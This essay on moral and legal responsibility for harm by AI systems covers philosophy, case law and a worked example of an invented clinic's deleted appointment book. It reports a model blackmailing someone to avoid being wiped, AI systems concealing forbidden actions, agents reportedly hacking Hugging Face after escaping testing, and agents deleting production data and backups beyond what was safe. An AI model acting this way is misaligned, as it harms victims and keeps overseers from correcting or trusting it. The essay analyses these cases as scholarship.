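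Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of conversations, so when it was given tools in an unfamiliar office, it acted on patterns learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Training a model directly on situations like the tests doesn't fully solve this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in those situations, but it still misbehaved in very different ones more often than later models did.

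The problem persists in newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that such training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in a narrow range of settings. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to find out why it acted as it did. If it declines to commit blackmail, for example, people may be unable to tell from its text whether it cared about the victim or suspected a test.

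Some evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test not used to devise them, in longer conversations and on larger models. But researchers could already define and measure these faults. An agent in the world also needs to respond well to moral reasons that nobody thought to include in a test.

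So the models respond to moral reasons, but unevenly. They resemble Tony, who sees that everyone else's pain matters but not that yours does. On Todd and Tognazzini's stricter standard, the system must have been able to recognise and act on the reason present in the particular case. The model that threatened Kyle plainly meets the first half of that standard, since it could recognise the reason.

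### Made to be that way

Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which people achieve by coming to see themselves as fair targets of resentment and gratitude. A language model can write that it sees itself this way, but its developers could have trained it to write the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues provide more telling evidence, finding that models trained on documents about Claude's character gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". Some difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. If a person described his values differently when asked about himself by name and when asked as "you", people would wonder whether those values were really his.

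A more general objection is that no AI could own its mechanism, because somebody designed it. Suppose scientists secretly operate on a kind woman while she sleeps and give her the values of a ruthless colleague. The next day she thinks things over in the ordinary way and ruins a rival. She responds to reasons as well as the colleague does, but many people would blame the scientists rather than her. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply this reasoning to robots. They argue that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, because of how it came to have its values.

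The usual reply is that people are shaped by others too, so if that were enough to excuse someone, it would excuse everyone. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, and List points out that parents help make a person who they are but aren't normally responsible for what that person does as an adult.

Someone who accepts the objection needs to explain how the operation differs from an upbringing. One difference is that the scientists overrode the woman's own values, whereas an AI had none before its training. But people would still hesitate to blame a ruthless adult whom the scientists had built from nothing, so this can't be the whole explanation. A better candidate is that most parents leave a child able to question what they taught. On that view, a designed agent could own its values if it could examine them and change them for good reasons.

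Many current systems do badly on this test because they stop learning before release. An agent might decide during one task that a value was mistaken, but unless it kept a record, it would begin the next task with the same value. Developers can also shape a model's values indirectly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in how to behave, but the models ended up with different values because the researchers had earlier trained them on different descriptions of their intended values. This counts less against artificial agents than it may seem to, since children can also draw different morals from the same lesson because of what their families taught them first.

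The objection is also weaker for bad behaviour than for good. The scientists wanted the woman to be ruthless, but Anthropic did not want its model to blackmail Kyle. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, the model was more like someone whose upbringing had left him unprepared than someone secretly reprogrammed by others. A model that refuses to blackmail after careful training is closer to the woman, since it does what its makers intended. The objection may therefore be a better reason to deny an AI credit for good behaviour than to excuse it for bad. It applies fully to an AI that a company secretly trains to defraud customers, but the company is to blame in that case whether or not the AI is.

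### Companies as a model

Companies are also artificial, and people often hold them responsible. List argues that this can be meant literally. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as having goals and beliefs, and if no other explanation works as well, he says, there is reason to think that the firm really is an agent. He applies the same reasoning to AI systems, and suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware consists of people.

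List illustrates why this matters with the ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge. An inquiry found the whole company sloppy, but the individuals' legal responsibility seemed to fall short of what had happened. List would hold the company itself responsible for the rest. He thinks an AI system might likewise be responsible when everyone around it was diligent. But he thinks the system must be fit to be held responsible, and he does not argue that it must be responsible just because somebody has to be.

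The comparison with companies is less helpful on fitness. A company is made up of people, while an AI system is only built and run by them. List thinks this can make an AI system more autonomous than a company. But a company can also draw on its members' moral abilities. The ferry company could have understood why open doors were dangerous because its managers could, and its directors could have been ashamed. An AI system has no members to supply these abilities. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, likewise argue that the differences between companies and AI systems make corporate responsibility the wrong model for AI. The case of companies shows that a responsible agent need not have a single human body, but it doesn't show that an AI system can respond to moral reasons.

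List would prefer systems used in high-stakes settings to be moral agents. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring this is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. The experiments on language models support this reply, because nobody yet knows how to certify that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in a job it has never done.

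### Blaming, retraining and arresting a machine

Even if an AI met all these requirements, blaming it might still achieve little. When someone blames a friend, they usually want her to see what she did and take more care, and often she does. An AI will readily write an apology, but if it keeps no memory of the conversation, the apology won't change how it acts in later ones.

Threats may do more harm than good. The model that blackmailed Kyle did so because it expected to be wiped. A similar system that expected punishment for misconduct might have a reason to hide it, and Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already tried to cover up forbidden actions.

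Retraining works better, at least in tests. Strawson would have classed it as managing someone rather than resenting him. But the training that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues consisted largely of explaining why some actions are better than others, and people also give such explanations to those they blame. If a system could learn from such an explanation in an ordinary conversation and act on it from then on, retraining and blame would begin to look alike.

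It is also unclear what anyone would be punishing, since thousands of copies of a model may be running at once. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* limits its proposals to agents that persist, remember and adapt, and proposes that each have an "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that a court could find it. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI might make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. List would also allow some AI systems limited rights and legal personhood under certain conditions, though he thinks a stronger moral status would depend on consciousness and remains very hypothetical.

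The paper's model for duties is a rule of maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it if nobody comes forward to pay. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. The paper's model for rights is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, partly because local Māori regard it as an ancestor to whom they owe care. A family might one day feel the same about an AI that had advised them for generations.

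An arrested ship could not have steered itself differently, but the rule doesn't require control because its purpose is to make sure that someone gets paid. The paper goes further when it includes "culpability" among the things a society could assign to an AI without settling whether it is conscious. A society can decide who pays, but deciding to blame an AI would not make the blame fair. Arresting a ship gets people paid because the ship is valuable and its owner usually wants it back. Arresting an AI agent with no owner and no money would stop it from hurting anyone else, but it would not compensate the victims.

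## How current law treats harm from AI decisions that nobody foresaw

Someone harmed by an AI system today has to find a person or company to sue, because courts do not treat the system itself as able to owe damages. The defendant will often reply that nobody told the system to do what it did and nobody foresaw it. That reply can defeat a negligence claim and often defeats a criminal charge, but it is much weaker against a claim over a defective product.

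### "The AI did it"

Air Canada tried something like this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could claim the reduction retroactively, so he booked. The airline's staff later told him that it did not allow retroactive claims. The chatbot had linked to another page of the website that gave the correct policy.

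Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (Law360, *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*). He rejected the argument because the chatbot was simply part of the website. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that he also found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he ordered it to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

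This was a finding of fault, but it rested on little evidence. Rivers did not name a test that the airline should have run or a warning that it had ignored, and the airline had given him no information about how the chatbot worked. He inferred carelessness mostly from the wrong answer. If every wrong answer proved carelessness, liability would in effect be strict. The inference was reasonable here because an airline can easily check what its chatbot tells people about its own fares. It would be less reasonable for an agent with an open-ended task. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

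California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known by its bill number, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may still offer evidence about *comparative fault*, meaning how far other people or organisations were to blame. The version introduced in January 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), had no clause preserving other defences.

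AB 316 therefore does not make anyone liable by itself. If a customer of the bank that Henry Brown's AI robbed sues the developer for negligence, the customer still has to show that the developer was careless. The developer may reply that it tested the system thoroughly, that no reasonable company would have expected it to rob a bank, or that Brown should have supervised it. But it may not argue that it isn't responsible because the AI itself chose to rob the bank. A burglar's free choice can break the causal chain between the burglary and the person who left the door unlocked, but under AB 316 an AI's choice cannot break the chain merely because the AI made it.

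The permitted argument, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, will be hard to separate from the forbidden one, that the system decided for itself, because both can rest on the same evidence. A developer who says that nobody could have foreseen the hacking will have to describe a system that chose its own means. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the argument would also work for a machine that makes no choices. The owners of the vat that erupted could say that nobody then knew about the chemical reaction, and a developer can say something similar about an unknown kind of failure. The vat's owners could not say that the vat decided for itself, so that argument fails the test. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

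Comparative fault could reopen the question if jurors were allowed to assign a share of the fault to the AI. If they found the AI 60 per cent at fault, the developer would pay only for the remaining 40 per cent, and for some kinds of loss nobody would pay the AI's share. But the clause concerns the fault of other persons and entities, and counting the AI as one of them would restore the defence that the legislature had just abolished.

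### An attack that California calls foreseeable

A lawsuit by California may test how specifically a company must foresee a harm to be liable for it. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that July by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed testing environment and without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on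 these allegations.

Bonta also alleges that these models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the claim that the harm was foreseeable, because knowing that a system is unpredictable is a reason to expect some sort of trouble. The dispute will probably depend on how specifically the harm is described, as it did for the burned boy in Edinburgh. Although very few people could have named the company that OpenAI's agents would attack, many more could have said that agents with hacking skills might get out of a poorly sealed test. Precautions against that would have protected Hugging Face as well as anyone else.

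OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

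The first point does not help OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because a problem that every lab has identified can hardly have surprised it. The point may help OpenAI argue that it was not careless, because it is hard to fault one company for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. But Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI ran the tests without adequate protection, and a company can postpone a test that it cannot contain. The improvements since July show that OpenAI took the attack seriously, but they do not show that it was careful beforehand.

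The court may never have to decide what was foreseeable, because Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than claiming damages for negligence. He wants the court to change how OpenAI operates, make it give up profits and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety, which he could prove even if nobody had foreseen the attack.

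### Products that keep changing

European product liability law requires much less foresight. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people injured by the product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

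The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It also treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer in recital 13, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that explain its articles. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The factors a court must consider include the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought that such unpredictability frees makers from responsibility, whereas the EU's legislators treated it as a feature the maker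 chose to build in. The two positions are compatible if Matthias is right about blame and the legislators are right about who should pay.

Under the directive, "control" has an unusual meaning, because a manufacturer has control of a product if it can supply updates, either itself or through somebody else. The 1985 rules let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, which made sense for products such as a bottle of cola. The new rules keep this defence but withdraw it for some defects, including those due to software or to a missing update that was needed for safety, if the product is still within the manufacturer's control.

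Suppose the lifting robot was gentle when it arrived at Tom's care home but learned over six months to pull harder. If its maker could update it over the internet throughout, the maker cannot defend itself by proving that the robot was safe on delivery. Nobody at the company was steering the arm, so nobody there had guidance control over Tom's injury. But the company could have corrected the robot at any time, a power more like a minister's authority over her officials.

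Tying liability to this power means that a manufacturer could limit its liability by giving up the ability to send updates, even though doing so would make the robot no safer for Tom. The directive itself does not oblige anyone to supply updates. But a court might find that a robot that keeps learning when nobody can correct it was already defective when it was sold.

Foresight becomes relevant again through a defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. A company therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions.

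It is unclear how courts will apply the defence to learning machines. The robot's maker could argue that no known test would have revealed that it would learn to pull too hard. Tom's lawyers could cite the English ruling on infected blood, which held that the equivalent defence in the 1985 rules does not cover a known risk. Learning systems are known to behave unexpectedly at times, so on that reasoning the defence would seldom protect an AI developer. The recital about unexpected behaviour also favours Tom, but a recital only guides how courts read the articles and cannot remove a defence that the articles grant.

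### Proving what went wrong

Tom would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. This could be nearly impossible with a neural network, since even its makers may not know why it acted as it did. The directive makes his task easier in several ways.

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once Tom has shown that his claim is plausible. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
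- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Tom need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes whichever he found too difficult to prove.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They apply whether or not anyone foresaw the harm, and they change who loses when the cause remains unclear. Without them, the maker of an uninterpretable system would often avoid liability, because the victim could not explain what had gone wrong inside the system.

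The directive does not help many other victims. Companies cannot claim under it, and individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so neither Moffatt nor the customers of Brown's bank could have relied on it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped some victims. It covered claims based on fault, including those against people who use AI systems. If a victim showed that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness had probably influenced the AI's output, the court could have presumed a causal link between the two. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. A victim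 who loses money because someone used an AI carelessly therefore has to prove that link under national law, which differs between member states.

### A distracted driver and a carmaker

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV. The car hit the SUV, killing Benavides and severely injuring Angulo.

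McGee settled with the victims. Angulo and Benavides's family also sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury found the car's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. According to CBT News, the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

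Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. They argued that nobody had to foresee McGee or his phone, because a company that sells a partly self-driving car should expect some owners to stop watching the road. *Benavides* gives little support to the idea of a responsibility gap, because McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, and the jury evidently thought that Tesla could have prevented it by designing the car differently.

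The jury's percentages determine how much of the compensation each party owes, not how much each party caused. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, McGee and Tesla would each score 1 if both their contributions were necessary for the crash, whatever share each had to pay. The new European directive would divide the compensation differently, because under it another person's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court in the EU found the car defective, Tesla would have to pay all the compensation and then try to recover some of it from McGee.

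The punitive damages required something worse than a defect. The jury instructions, quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives, safety or rights. In setting the amount, jurors had to consider what Tesla knew about the danger. A manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect it never noticed, but its state of mind matters when an award is meant to punish, a difference Hart would have approved of.

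In February 2026 the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, filed in support of Tesla in July. It argues that the punitive damages are excessive and that the law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The second argument also matters outside the car industry, because if common practice set the limit of what a company owes, no AI developer would be liable for leaving out a safeguard that all its competitors also left out. Common practice is some evidence of what is feasible, but every company in an industry can be careless in the same way.

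### Whose knowledge counts when a program makes a deal

Some legal rules depend on what a party actually knew. In contract law, if one party makes a fundamental mistake about the terms and the other knows it, the contract can be void. This rule works well enough when two people negotiate, but in the Singapore Court of Appeal case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), computer programs made the contracts.

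In April 2017, part of the software at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, stopped working after an oversight by staff, and the exchange almost ran out of offers to trade. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that fell back on a preset price when it lacked market data. The program offered to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, at the preset price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Quoine's software was forcing some customers to buy ether to cover their debts, and it accepted the offer on their behalf. B2C2 received about 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible.

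B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so four of the five judges looked at the state of mind of the person who had programmed its software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* describes their test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed. He had not set the price to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them.

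The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He reasoned that an honest trader who saw the trades would have thought that something had obviously gone wrong.

The majority relied on the fact that B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning the same input always produced the same output. It makes some sense to treat such a program as carrying out decisions the programmer had already made. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) also presents the ruling as being about deterministic algorithms. The trial judge had compared the programs to a kitchen blender and left open how the law should treat a machine that could be said to have a mind of its own.

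The majority's test would work badly for an AI agent that invents its own offers. Its developer would rarely know what it would offer, so the other side could hardly ever show that the developer knew of a mistake. A trading firm would then do better the less it understood its own software. Mance's approach avoids this, because an offer at 250 times the market price looks just as wrong whoever or whatever made it. But a court using his approach would be treating the firm as if it had known something that nobody there knew. That seems acceptable when the firm only loses a windfall, but it would be much harder to accept as a reason for sending someone to prison.

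### Why a crime is harder to prove

For most serious crimes, prosecutors have to prove what the accused himself intended or knew. If Brown lived in England, the obvious charge for the hacking would be unauthorised access under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The table shows how the elements of that offence apply to three versions of his story.

| What prosecutors must prove | Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | Brown thinks it might | The thought never occurs to him |
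|---|---|---|---|
| He caused a computer to perform a function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He intended to gain access to a program or data | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The access was unauthorised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He knew that at the time | Yes | Probably not | No |

The AI causes no difficulty when Brown wants the crime, because criminal law has long covered people who use someone else to commit an offence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and gave the apple to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder although he had not given the child the apple himself. His wife, whom lawyers call an *innocent agent*, was guilty of nothing. An AI can take the wife's place. But the doctrine requires someone behind the innocent agent to have a guilty mind, and nobody has one when Brown innocently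 asks for money.

In the middle version, Brown foresees the risk and runs it anyway, which would probably be enough for a civil court to call him careless. The offence requires much more than negligence, and taking a risk that the AI will break into a bank does not amount to intending it to, nor does suspecting that it will amount to knowing. Prosecutors would have a better case if he had deliberately avoided finding out, for example by telling the AI never to report how it got the money. Some other offences, such as criminal damage, require only recklessness, which in English law means that the accused was himself aware of a risk and unreasonably took it.

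What Brown does afterwards may be easier to prosecute. Someone who accidentally starts a fire, notices it and walks away can be guilty of arson, and a court might reason similarly about a user who sees his agent attacking a bank and lets it continue. If Brown learns only the next morning where the money came from and then dishonestly spends it, he may be guilty of theft. In both cases prosecutors would be relying on a choice he made after learning of the attack.

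In one scenario in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people through an online platform to register a company, arrange finance and organise meetings. Each task looks legal, and the people hired may know nothing about the scheme. The user did not want it, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent is not a legal person, so possibly nobody is criminally liable for the harm to the victims.

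The paper examines four parties in each of five scenarios, 20 combinations in all, and finds clear liability in only one, that of a user who intends to commit a crime. This count exaggerates the problem. Five of the combinations concern the AI agent itself, which nobody can prosecute under current law, and in ten others liability depends on what somebody knew. A crime also needs only one guilty person, so there is no gap in liability when one party is guilty and the others are innocent.

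The paper overstates how easily a user becomes liable when it says that someone who intended a small crime will be responsible for a larger one of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. English courts once applied a similar rule to accomplices, but in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention, not a substitute for it. A user who asks an agent to send a few fraudulent emails, and half expects it to empty people's bank accounts as well, may therefore be guilty only of the fraud he intended.

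Developers are even harder to convict. Internal tests might show that a company knew its system could commit crimes, but English criminal law seldom punishes people for merely failing to prevent someone else's offence. A company traditionally has a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to represent its "controlling mind and will" has one. In 2023 Parliament widened this rule for economic crimes to include the conduct of senior managers, but a manager who foresaw nothing still has no intention that the law can attribute to the company.

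Prosecutors also need evidence of what the user told the agent to do. If they have traced him and his instructions survive, they can see whether he asked for the crime. If he used a false identity and the records are gone, they cannot tell whether the agent followed his instructions or departed from them. A guilty user can exploit this by claiming that his agent misunderstood him.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict criminal liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, new offences of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose systems harm the public. The bypassing offences easily fit the control condition, since they punish a deliberate act. Strict liability for users is open to Hart's objection to Wootton. A user who took every sensible precaution could still become a criminal because of what his agent did, and he would have had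 no fair opportunity to avoid this except by never using one.

Britain already has an offence that comes closer to meeting that objection. Under a law in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The organisation can be convicted without having known about the fraud, but it has the power to take the precautions that would protect it from conviction. Parliament would have to change one element to create a similar offence for AI agents, because the current offence requires a person to commit the fraud, and an AI agent that deceives customers on its own initiative is not a person.

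## One case analysed sense by sense

Zoe Porter, whose thesis supplied the lifting robot and self-driving car examples, later worked with engineers and lawyers on a method for deciding who is responsible for what after an AI system does harm. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and sets out the ways to fill it in. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence can be a decision, an action or a failure to act by any of these, or a consequence such as an injury. Specifying both prevents some confusion, because a company can be responsible for releasing a system too early without being responsible for everything the system later does.

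They give "responsible" four senses: being a cause, having tasks or duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible.

### Changes to Hart's list

Porter and colleagues leave out capacity-responsibility because they assume that the people involved, including those who make up institutions, have it. They also assume that AI systems are not moral agents, on the grounds that such systems cannot choose to act otherwise. These assumptions are convenient after an accident, when investigators mostly need to find out which people did what, but they rule out AI systems being responsible from the start. The reason given is also weak, because Jones, in Frankfurt's example, could not have avoided shooting his rival either, and he still seems responsible. A better reason to deny that current systems are moral agents is that they respond unevenly to moral reasons.

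Hart had put moral blame and legal liability under one heading. Porter and colleagues separate them, which makes sense because blame and liability have different conditions. They also divide moral responsibility in two, following Gary Watson. An outcome is *attributable* to someone who helped to cause it, could have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is *accountable* for it, and so deserves resentment or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people expect from one another. The loss of the cargo is attributable to the captain who threw it overboard to save his crew, but he is not accountable for it, because he did nothing wrong.

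Porter and colleagues give the example of a crewless ship that loses its connection to its remote operator. The ship starts to steer itself, but rain and salt have blurred its cameras, and it does not recognise another vessel in time. Several sailors die in the collision. The analysis looks first for causes, then for duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. The operator sent no signal to turn, but this failure is not attributable to the operator, who had no way of sending one. Porter and colleagues then ask whether the operator could have raised the alarm by other means. The owner could probably have kept the cameras in better condition and foreseen the danger of neglecting them.

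Starting with causes can make people defensive. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. They reply that being a cause is necessary but not sufficient for either legal liability or moral responsibility. This is right about moral responsibility as they define it, but legal liability doesn't always require being a cause. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally.

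### The missing appointments

The following case is invented. In spring 2027, Nora, the manager of an eye clinic in Ireland, tells an AI agent to cut the clinic's computer storage bill by a third. The clinic's IT company installed the agent, which another firm built, and gave it permission to delete anything the clinic stores, including backups. The agent lists 31 items it takes to be unused and asks Nora to approve their deletion. One of them, whose name is a string of letters and digits, is the clinic's current appointment book, which the agent has mistaken for an old copy. Nora approves the list, and the agent deletes the appointment book and its backup.

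The clinic texts patients the date of their next injection a week beforehand. Without the appointment book, no messages go out and several patients miss their treatment. One of them, Declan, permanently loses part of his sight. The developer had tested the agent thoroughly and never seen it make this mistake.

Similar deletions have already happened. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an AI coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. Health care organisations are using agents too. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports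 a survey of 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy in health care. It found that 28 per cent of organisations already had agents in production, and 72 per cent of the officials said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. The survey was for a digital security company, which has an interest in such findings.

The table applies Vincent's six concepts to the four parties. The IT company is the deployer, and the clinic is the user.

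| Concept | Developer | Deployer | Clinic | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes, through its staff | Yes, through its staff | Yes, through Nora and her colleagues | Disputed, because it responds unevenly to moral reasons |
| Causal | Yes, it built the agent | Yes, it let the agent delete the backup | Yes, Nora set the task and approved the list | Yes, it deleted the records |
| Role | To test the agent and warn of known faults | To set safe permissions and protect the backup | To see that patients get their treatment | It had a task but, on the usual view, no duty |
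| Outcome | Probably not, because it tested with care | Yes, because it should have kept the backup out of reach | Disputed, because Nora could not tell what the item was | No, if it had no duty to breach |
| Virtue | Its careful testing counts in its favour | One lapse is too little to judge by | One approval is too little to judge by | Unclear, because a good record does not prove willingness |
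| Liability | No blame, but it may owe compensation | Blame, and probably compensation | It must contact patients and explain; the rest is disputed | None, because nobody can sue it and it owns nothing |

The verdict on the IT company follows from Vincent's four conditions for answering for an outcome. The company left the backup where the agent could delete it. If the backup had survived, the clinic could have restored the appointment book in time to treat Declan. The company ought to have kept the backup somewhere else, because a clinic without its records cannot look after its patients.

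The verdict on the developer is less certain. Ryan and colleagues note that there is little agreement on good practice for making machine learning safe, so it is hard to say how much testing was enough. The PocketOS case had shown that agents can delete backups, and the developer could perhaps have designed its agent so that it never deleted an original and its backup together.

The agent caused Declan's injury as directly as anyone did. For Beckers, an agent is responsible only if it believed that some other action would make the harm less likely. This agent believed it was deleting an old copy, so he would not call it responsible. If it had instead believed there was a 10 per cent chance that the clinic was still using the file, and could have moved the file to cheaper storage, it would be responsible in his sense. To decide whether it was also to blame, Beckers would consider how bad the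 outcome was, whether it was worse than the alternative, and how burdensome the action was for the agent.

Virtue affects only the liability row. If the IT company had already lost two other clients' records in the same way, it would answer for Declan's injury just the same, but people would blame it more. For the agent, virtue is a separate question from capacity, as it was for eight-year-old Jane. An agent that had deleted files carefully for years would have the history that Vincent requires, but it is much harder to say whether the agent was sincerely willing to act rightly.

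### Locating the disagreement

The IT company says the clinic is responsible because Nora approved the deletion, while the clinic says the company is responsible. Vincent would have them work out which concept of responsibility they disagree about, and then whether they disagree about a fact or a norm.

They disagree about Nora's role, specifically whether it was her job to check each item on the list. They agree about causes, because both accept that the appointment book would have survived if she had refused. No one doubts that she is a capable adult.

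Part of this is a question of fact. The contract may specify who had to check, and emails may show whether anyone told Nora that the list could include records still in use. Ryan and colleagues look for duties that nobody has assigned or communicated, or that two parties both have. Here, the company may have assumed that the clinic would recognise its own files, and the clinic may have assumed that the company's agent would list only rubbish.

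Ryan and colleagues recommend finding such problems beforehand by having the *safety case* state who is responsible for each precaution. Makers and operators of safety-critical systems usually write this document to explain why the system is acceptably safe to use. After an accident, a court can use it to find out what went wrong, and an engineer can use it to show that she did her part.

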